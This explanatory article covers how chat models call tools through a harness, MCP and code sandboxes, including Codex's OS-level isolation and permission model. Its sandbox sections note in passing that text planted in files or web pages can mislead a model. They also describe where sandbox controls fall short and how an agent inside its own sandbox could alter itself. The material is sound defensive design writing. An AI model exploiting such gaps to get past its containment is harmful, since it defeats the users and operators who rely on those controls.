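# Tool use in language-model chat systems: how code interpreters and other tools work, and how to evaluate the whole system

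## What a language model does alone and what a tool adds

A chat system such as ChatGPT or Claude usually consists of a language model, which produces text, and ordinary software around it, which can run other programs and feed their output back to the model. These other programs, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, are called tools. The user sees one assistant, and test scores are often published under the model's name alone, even though a Python interpreter may have done the arithmetic and a search engine must have fetched this morning's news.

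### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index number in a fixed vocabulary. English tokens mostly match whole words. Words in other languages more often span several tokens. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

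Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "So long and thanks for", in the textbook's example, "all" might get 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A small routine picks one of them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole text is then a product of conditional probabilities, one per token, where the bar means "given":

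P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", the chance that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The pick is usually a weighted random draw, called sampling. Always taking the most likely token gives the same, rather dull text every time. A plain draw can produce something odd, because the small probabilities of thousands of very unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of picking one. The common compromise is a setting called temperature, written τ. The network first gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the token's probability is exp(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Setting τ = 1 gives the probabilities above. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, τ = 0.1 raises it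 to 0.95, and τ = 10 makes the four candidates nearly equally likely. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a model with a tool may call it on one run and skip it on the next.

A language model alone can draw only on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and on the text in front of it. The context window is the maximum amount of that text, in tokens, including the operator's standing instructions, the conversation, any pasted document and the response so far. In July 2023, the software developer Willison (2023) noted that Anthropic's new Claude 2 had a window of 100,000 tokens. Three years later, Jurafsky and Martin write of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Text in the window doesn't change the weights, so the model loses whatever it learned from a conversation when the conversation ends.

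A model can also use its context window as scratch paper. Each intermediate step it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict every later token, so it can work through a hard problem as a series of easier ones. Researchers first got this behavior by putting worked examples in the prompt, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers now train models to write such steps by default. Current models do ordinary arithmetic without trouble and can solve many very hard math problems.

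A language model is trained in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining alone makes a poor assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model continued with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment shifts it toward responses that people or other models rank higher, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that pass a program's check. Each stage changes which tokens are likely, but the model still generates text by predicting tokens. The textbook says "it's all just predicting tokens", which describes the form of the output and doesn't limit how good the predictions can get.

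### Where text alone runs out

Suppose a user uploads a sales file of 40,000 rows, each with a date, a product and an amount, and asks for the total in each month. At about 15 tokens a row, the file is about 600,000 tokens long, which is more than many context windows can hold. Even in a window large enough for the file, it leaves less room for anything else.

Even if the data fits in the context window, the model still has to total 40,000 amounts by month by writing text. If it writes a running total after every row, at perhaps ten tokens each, that adds another 400,000 tokens, and an error in any total carries through to the end. If the model makes an error in one row in 10,000, and errors are independent, the chance of a run without errors is 0.9999 to the power of 40,000, or under 2%. At one error in 100,000 rows, the chance rises to about 67%. This calculation is crude, because errors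 cluster and a model can check its work, but it shows why a model that adds two numbers well can still be a poor choice for adding 40,000. Text-only reasoning also has formal limits, but the problem here doesn't depend on them.

A program that does the job is very short:

```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", parse_dates=["date"])
print(df.groupby(df["date"].dt.to_period("M"))["amount"].sum())
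```

The code above is a few dozen tokens long. The interpreter runs it over the rows, and the model reads only the result, one line per month. The rows never need to enter the context window, except perhaps the first few, which show the model the column names. The model still has to choose the right program, because the interpreter adds exactly what the program tells it to add. If the file has the day before the month, or lists refunds as positive amounts, the code can run without an error and print wrong totals.

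A language model without tools is poor at exact computation, at handling large amounts of data, and at answering questions about events after its training. Making the model bigger does not help much with the last of these, because facts change. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a Google dialogue model, gives the examples of Rafael Nadal's age and the current time in California. Private facts, such as those in a user's sales file, are out of reach for a similar reason, since no amount of web text would include them.

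A language model also needs a tool to take actions. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that the only thing language models can do "out-of-the-box is emit text". A model can write a flawless instruction to send an email, but some other process has to send the email.

Many tasks don't need tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists translation, summarization and sentiment analysis as tasks where tools had helped little. The tools available for these tasks were mostly other neural networks, often weaker than the model that would call them.

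### Tool, harness, system

Wang and colleagues define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. The program can be anything from a four-function calculator to another language model. A tool call is text in an agreed format. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a paper on how models learn to use tools, describes the model as generating this text token by token, as it does all its other output.

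The harness is the software that builds the model's input, detects tool calls in the model's output and carries them out, adds the results to the text the model reads next, and determines when to stop. For the sales file, the model writes the program, the harness passes it to the interpreter, the interpreter calculates the totals, the harness adds them to the context, and the model writes the reply. The system is the combination of model, harness, tools and settings that the user interacts with.

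People use the terms for these systems inconsistently. Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, and its engineers point out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* described a field in which people still confused these terms. Researchers also differ on what counts as an agent. Jurafsky and Martin include a model that calls a calculator, while Wang and colleagues doubt that the word fits a model whose tools only compute and never observe or change the outside world.

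A code interpreter runs the program the model writes, using any files the user has supplied, and returns the output, any errors and any new files. It often cannot access the internet. OpenAI's first version ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no internet access. *Code Interpreter*, a help page from the French developer Mistral, says the code in its similar feature cannot fetch a file from a web address. One of the page's sample requests is to load a CSV file and plot sales by month.

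A search tool, by contrast, retrieves text from the public web but doesn't do the calculations a user asks for. It could find last year's exchange rates for the sales report but couldn't total a column. Search can also work without changing anything. For example, OpenAI limited its 2023 browsing tool to requests that fetch pages, so it couldn't submit forms.

Retrieval resembles search but looks through a chosen collection, such as a company's documents or a user's notes, and returns the passages that best match a query. It is the wrong tool for the monthly totals, even though the file is too long to read, because it would return only a few dozen of the 40,000 rows. Those rows might look relevant, but they wouldn't be enough to compute the totals.

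Tools that act on outside services can send an email, book a flight or move a calendar entry. A mistake here takes effect immediately, whereas a wrong sum inside a sandbox does no harm until somebody relies on it. The categories overlap, and Wang and colleagues show that one database query can compute, read and modify data at once.

### From LaMDA to built-in tools

Language models called tools before ChatGPT was released. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. The model wrote commands (search, click a link, scroll, quote a passage), and a program carried them out through Microsoft's Bing search service. After each command, the program gave the model a new written summary of the current state, which was the model's only record of earlier steps. A pretrained model could not have used this browser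 because it had not learned the command format, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. That figure measures the whole system, because the model generated 64 answers to each question and a second model, trained on human preferences, chose which one to submit.

LaMDA followed in January 2022 with a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system. In Thoppilan and colleagues' design, each tool took a string and returned a list of strings. Given "135+7721", for example, the calculator returned "7856". The harness sent each string to all three tools, and any tool that could not parse it returned an empty list. The first word of the model's output showed where to send it, "TS" for the toolset or "User" for the person, and the harness ended the loop after a fixed number of queries,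 four in the paper's example. In that example, the model's draft told a user that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had helped inspire Miró, which the dates rule out. After two lookups, the system dropped the claim and mentioned Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a museum page. For the largest version, 73.2% of responses about the outside world could be traced to a known source, well below the share for people with the same search tools. *Toolformer* (2023) used a similar set of five tools but is better known for how its model learned to call them.

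Tools reached a mass-market product in 2023, when OpenAI added them to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company announced plugins on March 23, began rolling out browsing and third-party plugins to paying subscribers on May 12, and began rolling out Code Interpreter to them on July 6. OpenAI switched browsing off on July 3 because it could give users the full text of a web page if they asked for it. The company restored browsing in late September and announced that ChatGPT was no longer limited to data from before September 2021. By then Code Interpreter had been renamed Advanced Data Analysis. The third-party plugins, which let ChatGPT use services from companies such as Expedia and Instacart, fared worst. Willison wrote that June that he used browsing and Code Interpreter daily but had not kept using any of the third-party plugins.

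OpenAI later merged a tool that clicked and typed on websites with one that wrote long research reports. Its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes the result as a mode that users could switch on in any conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview* now lists web search, research reports, data analysis by running code, and scheduled tasks as built-in tools. ChatGPT can also use outside services again. Since October 2026, users have been able to connect an iCloud calendar and have ChatGPT change the entries. That month, OpenAI also released a version of GPT-6 that can start answering while its tools are still running. Mistral now lists its separate Code Interpreter as a legacy feature and gives paying users a native one instead.

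## How a tool call works, step by step

To get the monthly totals from `sales.csv`, the harness starts with an input made up of its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. It then runs the model in a loop, which fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
input = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat up to the step limit:
    response = model(input)
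    add response to input
    if response contains no tool call:
        show response to the user and stop
    for each tool call in response:
        if the tool exists, the inputs are valid and the harness allows the call:
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = an error message
        add result to input
```

Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, gives nearly the same loop in Python, without the checks or the step limit. The model keeps nothing between passes, so the harness must supply the whole input again each time. With OpenAI's reasoning models, that input includes the reasoning the model wrote before the call, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*.

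Two 2022 papers described this loop in general terms. *MRKL Systems*, from AI21 Labs, proposed connecting a language model to separate modules, such as a calculator or a database, with a router to send each request to a suitable one. *ReAct*, by researchers at Princeton and Google, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, whose results came back as observations. According to its abstract, which Lambert quotes, the reasoning helps the model "induce, track, and update action plans", while the actions bring in outside information. WebGPT and LaMDA already ran such loops, but their developers had trained each model to use its own set of commands. *ReAct* instead prompted a general-purpose model with a few worked examples.

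### A failed call and a corrected one

Harnesses usually describe tools in JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside braces. A description of a Python interpreter might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "run_python",
  "description": "Runs Python code and returns what it prints, including errors. Uploaded files are in the working directory.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
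      "code": {"type": "string", "description": "The program to run"}
    },
    "required": ["code"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `parameters` field holds a schema that defines the tool's inputs and their types. This tool takes one input, `code`, which must be a string. OpenAI inserts such descriptions into the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, using a syntax the model saw in training. The description is therefore part of the prompt, so its wording matters. Anthropic's *How tool use works* points out that the model never receives the tool's own code. OpenAI suggests that developers check whether an intern could use the tool correctly from the description alone.

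Suppose the model hasn't looked at the file yet and guesses that the column of amounts has the name `sales`. It generates this call:

```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "run_python",
  "arguments": {
    "code": "import pandas as pd\ndf = pd.read_csv('sales.csv', parse_dates=['date'])\nprint(list(df.columns))\nprint(df.groupby(df['date'].dt.to_period('M'))['sales'].sum())"
  }
}
```

The call names a real tool and supplies a string, so it passes the harness's checks. The interpreter loads the file, prints the column names and then stops with an error. This is the result, with the error report cut to its last line:

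```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "is_error": true,
  "output": "['date', 'product', 'amount']\nKeyError: 'Column not found: sales'"
}
```

A harness could give up here and show the user an error. It does better to pass the result to the model, because the result contains the real column names. On its next pass, the model generates a corrected call:

```json
{
  "id": "call_2",
  "name": "run_python",
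  "arguments": {
    "code": "import pandas as pd\ndf = pd.read_csv('sales.csv', parse_dates=['date'])\nprint(df.groupby(df['date'].dt.to_period('M'))['amount'].sum())"
  }
}
```

This time the interpreter prints one line per month, of which the first two might be:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "is_error": false,
  "output": "date\n2025-01    401213.40\n2025-02    387950.15\n..."
}
```

On the third pass, the model replies with the monthly totals and doesn't call a tool. The user may not see any of the failed attempt.

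### What the model predicts and what the tool supplies

All of this text ends up in a single sequence of tokens, but the tokens come from different places. Let x be the initial input, c₁ and c₂ the two calls, r₁ and r₂ their results, and y the reply. The model's probability for everything it generated is:

P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁, r₁) × P(y | x, c₁, r₁, c₂, r₂)

There is no factor for r₁ or r₂, because the harness copies them into the context. The interpreter computes the totals in r₂, and the model then predicts the totals in its reply token by token. A current model can easily copy twelve numbers, but nothing in the loop guarantees that the copy is right.

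The harness also has to stop the model at the end of a call. Otherwise the model would continue by making up a plausible result. Many models therefore end a call with a special token, much like the one that ends a response. vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser*, a documentation page for software that runs models on Apple computers, shows the format used by OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, whose weights anyone can download. In that format, a special token opens a channel for working messages, and the tool's name follows. Other special tokens indicate that the inputs are in JSON, mark where the inputs start, and end the call. The final answer goes in a different channel and ends with a different token.

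The harness identifies calls by these markers rather than by the wording of the text. Gruppetta's *3. How can words turn into actions?* gives the example of a reply that shows the user what a weather request looks like in JSON. This doesn't trigger a weather lookup because the JSON is inside an ordinary text reply.

### Why a valid call can still be wrong

Models usually get the syntax of a call right, but one missing brace or wrong type can break the program that receives it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* mentions a model that writes the text "2" where the tool expects a number. Constrained decoding rules out such errors. Software turns the tool's schema into a grammar and, before each token, works out which tokens the grammar permits next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p gives the model's original probabilities,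 the new probability of a permitted token i is:

p(i) / (the sum of p(j) over all tokens j in A)

Suppose the tool needs a whole number, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark (which would begin a string), 0.3 to the digit 2, 0.1 to the digit 3, and 0.1 to various words. Only the digits are allowed, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the probabilities of the quotation mark and the words become 0.

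The constraint can apply to only part of the response. *Structural Tag Usage*, from the documentation of XGrammar, an open-source library for constrained decoding, shows an output that begins with free text ("I will call a tool now") and has to follow a JSON schema only between the markers of the call. OpenAI recommends always turning on strict mode, its version of constrained decoding, although strict mode doesn't support every feature of JSON Schema.

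None of this would have helped with the misnamed column. The failed call was valid because the schema requires a string and the program was a string. A program full of syntax errors would have been valid too. OpenAI also lets developers supply their own grammar for a tool's input. A strict enough grammar for Python could exclude syntax errors, but it wouldn't contain the column names of a newly uploaded file.

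A schema can also lead a model to invent a value. If a tool requires a location and the user hasn't given one, any call the model makes has to contain some location. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows a model responding to "What's the weather?" with a call for the weather in New York. Anthropic adds that its Opus models are much more likely than its smaller Sonnet models to ask the user for the missing value.

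Schemas also don't specify conventions such as date formats. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in late 2025, describes a tool for filing support tickets that takes the due date as a string. The schema accepts both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024", though the ticket system may accept only one. In Anthropic's own tests, putting sample calls in the tool description raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%. Models newer than the 2025 ones tested may need the samples less, but no model can infer a private convention that isn't in its input.

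### Who runs the tool

In most tool use on Anthropic's platform, the application developer runs the tool. Anthropic returns the model's call to the developer's program, which runs it and sends back the result in a new request. A company that keeps its sales data in its own database would work this way. The company controls what the query can access, and only the result leaves its machines, but it has to write and maintain the code that runs each call and returns the result.

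Anthropic runs some tools itself, including web search and code execution. The developer switches the tool on, sends one request and normally gets back a finished answer, though the model may make several passes to produce it. On Alibaba's platform for its Qwen models, for example, a single request with the code interpreter switched on triggers several passes, and the reported token count is their total. When someone compares two models on the same request, one model may therefore make a single pass while the other makes ten.

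Anthropic also limits the number of passes in its own loop. When the model reaches the limit, the API returns a response labeled as unfinished, and the developer has to send the conversation back for the work to continue. A test harness that doesn't check for the label would mark the response as a wrong answer.

Some tools fall in between, such as those for running shell commands and editing files. Anthropic publishes standard descriptions of these tools and has trained Claude on them, but the developer's program runs them. According to Anthropic, Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

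A model can also put several calls in one response. If the user wants the monthly totals in dollars, euros and yen, the system needs two or three exchange rates, and no rate depends on another. The model can call for all the lookups in one response, and the harness can run them in parallel and return the results together. The sales-file calls had to be sequential because the corrected program depended on the column names in the first result. Parallel calls save time, but they are risky when two calls change the same thing, such as a calendar entry. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers switch off parallel calls.

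### The Model Context Protocol

If ten chat applications each need to reach twenty services, developers could have to write 200 separate connections. With a shared standard, they need 30 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each service. Anthropic introduced one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. MCP has spread widely, with close to half a billion downloads of its main software kits a month, according to the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026).

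An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It can run on the user's own computer and read local files, or run elsewhere and query a company's database. The chat application, called the host, creates a separate client to carry messages to and from each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, so a server receives only what the host passes on and can't see into other servers.

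A client sends `tools/list` to get the name, description and input schema of each tool. To have the server run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs. The harness translates between these messages and the format its model uses, so the model needs no training on MCP. If the sales data were in a company database, the company's server might list a tool called `query_sales`, and the harness would put that tool's description in the model's input, next to the description of `run_python`.

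The protocol also standardizes errors. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) treats a call to a nonexistent tool as a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. If the tool runs and fails, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag, and the specification recommends that the application show this result to the model so the model can correct the call. The misnamed column would be this kind of failure.

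MCP leaves many decisions to the harness. It covers the exchange of context and "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" or how they manage the context they receive. The harness decides which tools the model sees, how much of a long result to keep, when to stop, and which calls need the user's approval. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It requires applications to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`, so the harness has to tell them apart. Two applications with the same model and servers can therefore perform quite differently.

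The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol. Every request now stands alone, so any copy of a server can answer it. If a server needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The project found that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. However, the model has to copy the identifier correctly.

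### What the loop costs

Tool descriptions take up tokens even when the model doesn't call a tool. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions to any request that includes a tool, in addition to the descriptions themselves. The description of `run_python` is about 100 tokens, but large collections of tools use far more. In late 2025, Anthropic counted about 26,000 tokens for 35 GitHub tools, about 21,000 for 11 Slack tools, and about 55,000 for a setup with five servers. It had seen descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in one case.

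Results can be even longer. If the program for the sales file printed every row, the result would contain the 600,000 tokens that the tool was supposed to keep out of the context window. Harnesses usually cut long results. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that Pi, a coding harness, gives the model only the last 2,000 lines of a shell command's output, and the model has to open a file to see the rest. This saves tokens but can hide an error message near the top of a long output.

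The model also reads the growing input again on every pass. If the initial input has B tokens and each call with its result adds d tokens, the number of tokens that the model reads over n passes is:

n × B + d × n(n − 1)/2

For the sales file, with B = 2,000, d = 300 and three passes, the total is 6,900 tokens. If a task takes 50 passes, starts with 60,000 tokens (mostly tool descriptions) and adds 1,000 tokens a step, the model reads about 4.2 million tokens, and 3 million of them come from reading the same initial input 50 times.

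Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation from the start of the input up to the first difference from an earlier request. Listing the same tools in a new order can undo the saving, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order. Cached text still takes up room in the context window.

Every tool call also adds delay. It requires at least one more round trip, and each model pass takes from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, not counting the tool's own running time. For a simple question, this overhead can take longer than the work itself. In code mode, the model avoids most of these passes by writing a program that calls several tools and then reading only the program's final output.

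### Loading tool descriptions only when needed

The model doesn't need the descriptions of 35 GitHub tools to answer a request for monthly totals. With on-demand loading, the harness leaves most descriptions out of the initial input and gives the model a search tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the model sends a query such as "weather", the search compares it with the names and descriptions of all the tools, and the API adds the full descriptions of the three to five best matches to the conversation. The model can then call one of them. Prompt caching still works because the new descriptions go after the existing text.

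In one example from Anthropic, this cut the tokens in use before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. It also helped the model pick the right tool, raising accuracy on Anthropic's tests with large tool collections from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The accuracy gain was much smaller for the better model and may have shrunk further since, but the token savings don't depend on how good the model is.

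Companies disagree somewhat on how many tools are too many. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but calls this a soft suggestion. Anthropic says Claude gets significantly worse at choosing tools when it has 30 to 50 of them. According to GitHub's *Tool search*, the company's command-line assistant loads every tool when there are fewer than roughly 30, because the savings below that aren't worth the extra step.

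The search can also miss a tool because its description is vague, and the model can't call a tool whose description it never receives. Anthropic gives "Execute order query" as an example of a bad description for a tool that looks up customer orders. Its improved version mentions date ranges, order status and total amounts, terms that a search for last month's sales might match.

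## Running the model's code in a sandbox

The harness passes the program for the monthly totals to `run_python` and gets back a few lines of text. In between, other software finds a place to run the program, puts the sales file there, runs the code and collects the output. That place is normally a sandbox, because the model may write a harmful program, either by mistake or because text planted in a file or web page has misled it.

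### From the call to the output

The harness first checks whether the conversation already has an environment for running code. If not, it starts one from an image, a stored file system that contains Python and common libraries such as pandas. Installing pandas for every conversation would take far longer than adding up the sales and would need network access.

The harness can copy the sales file into the environment, or it can mount the folder that holds the file, which makes that outside folder visible inside. If a program overwrites a copy of `sales.csv`, the user still has the original, but a program with write access to a mounted folder can change the user's own file. In ChatGPT, uploaded files appear in `/mnt/data`.

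The interpreter then runs the program. The software around it records two streams of text, one for ordinary output and one for errors. When the program ends, that software also records an exit code, which is zero for success, and looks for new files. Suppose the user has seen the totals and now wants a chart and a table to download. The model might send this program:

```python
monthly = df.groupby(df["date"].dt.to_period("M"))["amount"].sum()
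monthly.to_csv("monthly.csv")
monthly.plot.bar().figure.savefig("monthly.png")
```

The program prints nothing, so the tool result can be very short:

```json
{
  "exit_code": 0,
  "stdout": "",
  "stderr": "",
  "files": ["monthly.csv", "monthly.png"]
}
```

The harness can show the chart to the user, but the model has received only a file name. To check for problems such as overlapping labels, the model needs a tool that adds the image to its input. Ronacher points out that an ordinary shell command can't do this, because only the harness can add images to the model's input. Without using such a tool, the model can still write a confident description of a chart it hasn't seen.

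Saving a table to disk also helps with long output. If the harness cuts off a printed table after a certain number of lines, the program has to run again to recover the rest. If the table was saved, the model can print whichever rows it needs from the complete file.

The program above relies on `df`, the table that an earlier call loaded. This works if the interpreter keeps running between calls, as it does in a notebook. If every call starts a new Python process, `df` doesn't exist and the program has to load the file again.

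Keeping variables saves time but can produce wrong results without an error message. Suppose the user notices a mistake and uploads a corrected `sales.csv`. `df` still holds the old rows, so the chart shows the old totals. Variables can also be lost when a service shuts down an idle environment. The conversation still records that `df` loaded correctly, but the variable is gone and the file may be too. If the file is still there, the model can restore `df` by running the earlier program again. The results may differ, though, if the program drew a random sample or downloaded a page that has since changed.

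### What separates the code from the computer

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data over a network. It does this by making a request called a system call. Isolation methods differ mainly in what handles those requests.

| Method | What stands between the code and the computer | What they still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The computer's own kernel refuses requests that break the rules | The kernel, the installed programs and most files | A small delay per call, and different rules for each operating system |
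| Container | The kernel gives the code its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel | Building and storing an image |
| Intercepting kernel, such as gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls | The host kernel, for the few requests the second kernel makes | Slower file and network access, and some software that doesn't run |
| Small virtual machine | The code has a complete kernel of its own on virtual hardware | The physical hardware and the software that divides it up | Start-up time and memory for each machine |

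With the methods lower in the table, a flaw in the host's kernel exposes less. This matters most for a chat service, because it runs code for strangers side by side. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers whose products run code from a model, recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

On a personal computer, operating-system rules are often enough, and they are fast. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models locally, reports that these rules add 50 milliseconds per call on Linux, 110 on a Mac and 164 on Windows. Fifty calls on Windows would add about eight seconds. Unsloth also offers a mode that scans the text of each call for dangerous commands. This mode is weaker because the scan has to recognize every harmful command, while an operating-system rule protects a file no matter which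 command tries to open it.

Operators can also combine methods. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers gVisor inside a larger cluster of monitored machines. akingscote also suggests that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding on one's own computer, while tests of a model's hacking ability need a whole system of controls.

Developers also have to decide whether to put the harness inside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes run the whole coding agent in a small virtual machine, and software outside it adds passwords and keys to the agent's requests, so the agent never handles them (Bisi, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Kits*). In the prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026), the agent instead runs on the Mac as usual and sends each command to a separate Linux machine, which can access only the folders the user has mounted. Willison chose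 this arrangement partly because an agent inside its own sandbox can change itself or its surroundings, which makes the boundary harder to check.

### Limits on time, memory, files and network

A program with a faulty loop can run forever, so the harness sets a time limit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, code that calls several tools stops after ten minutes unless it can run in the background.

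Memory limits guard against mistakes that are just as easy to make. The sales file has only 40,000 rows, but suppose the model tries to attach each month's total to each sale and mistakenly joins the file to itself by month. With about 3,333 sales a month, every sale matches 3,333 rows, so the result has 12 × 3,333², or about 133 million, rows. At 100 bytes a row, that needs about 13 gigabytes. With a memory limit, the program fails but the rest of the machine keeps running. The interpreter usually crashes too, and its variables are lost.

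File limits differ for reading and writing. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the defaults for shell commands that Claude Code runs on a user's computer. With the sandbox on, a command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys. Users can block access to particular files, but a short list of readable files is hard to write because a program needs to read many files just to start.

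Letting a program read many files is less risky when its network access is blocked, because it has no direct way to send private data anywhere. In Claude Code's sandbox, all connections go through a proxy that checks each address against a list of allowed sites, and the list starts empty.

When the sandbox has no network access, the model's code can't install a missing library, fetch last year's exchange rates, copy a project from GitHub or query a company's database. Some of these limits have workarounds. A search tool usually runs outside the sandbox, so the model can look up twelve exchange rates and type them into the program. This is impractical for the daily rates of thirty currencies, because the model would have to copy every figure through its context window.

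A sandbox restricts only the code that runs inside it, so a system's other tools can still reach websites and files that the sandbox blocks. Anthropic warns that the list of allowed sites doesn't limit Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, and that a rule against reading a file from the shell doesn't stop the built-in file reader, because those tools follow separate permission rules. MCP servers on the same computer also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work directly on Windows.

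### Codex on the user's own computer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its sandbox on by default. In *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026), Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, describes how Codex runs commands on a user's machine within limits the user controls. Bolin presents the sandbox as one layer of defense on top of the company's training of its models. The aim was to let Codex work in the user's existing setup, with its files and programs.

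In the standard mode, OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands in the workspace, the folder where the user started it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has to ask before it writes anywhere else or uses the network. OpenAI's *Permissions* also lists a read-only profile and a full-access profile that removes the restrictions. OpenAI says limits on a command also apply to any program the command starts, such as a test runner.

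Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only even in the standard mode, including `.git`, which holds a project's version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. Changes to these folders could affect what other programs do later, outside the sandbox.

Codex relies on the operating system to enforce these limits. It uses Seatbelt on a Mac, and on Linux it uses a tool called bubblewrap with a system-call filter called seccomp. Some outside evidence for the limits comes from *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, in which Willison (2025) concluded that Codex could write only to folders the user had approved and had no outgoing network connection by default. At that time, the Linux version used a different file-restriction tool, Landlock.

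Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen, the engineer who built one, explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users previously had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything. OpenAI rejected Windows' built-in disposable virtual machine, despite its much stronger isolation, because Codex needs the user's actual project and tools, and because home editions of Windows don't include it. Another built-in option suited apps whose needs are known in advance, which isn't the case for a coding agent.

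OpenAI's first prototype restricted file writes effectively. Windows allowed a write only if both the user's permissions and a separate identity created for the sandbox permitted it. The network restriction was much weaker because it relied on settings that a program could ignore and still connect. The current design runs commands under a new Windows account and uses the firewall to block that account's outgoing traffic. However, the user needs administrator rights to set up the sandbox, and the setup has to give the new account permission to read many ordinary folders.

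These restrictions also reduce how often Codex has to ask for permission. Willison argues that frequent requests are a safety problem because people who have to approve every action soon approve without reading. Codex can also send requests to leave the sandbox to a second AI agent, which looks for signs of data theft or destruction and can refuse. This agent reviews only actions that would have needed approval anyway, not work inside the sandbox.

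Codex also has a cloud version, whose environment can go online during setup to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes any passwords and keys that setup used, and the agent starts work offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

### ChatGPT Work in the cloud

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, on July 9, 2026, for paying subscribers. OpenAI says it runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, while the desktop app can also use local files with the user's permission. Tibo Sottiaux, who heads Codex at the company, has described the cloud version as the full Codex harness running with a powerful virtual machine. 龙 writes in *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview, that some users had trained another model in it or installed the 3D program Blender.

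Much of the rest comes from outsiders examining the products. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) describes how Work's cloud environment differed from that of the ordinary Chat mode in late August, based on extensive use of the product. Code in Work could reach the internet, apparently with access to all sites by default, though users could restrict it to a list. Chat's environment blocked attempts to install software or contact websites. It had allowed installation in January, and Willison found no announcement of the change. Claude's equivalent allowed access only to a short list of sites, for installing packages and copying code from GitHub.

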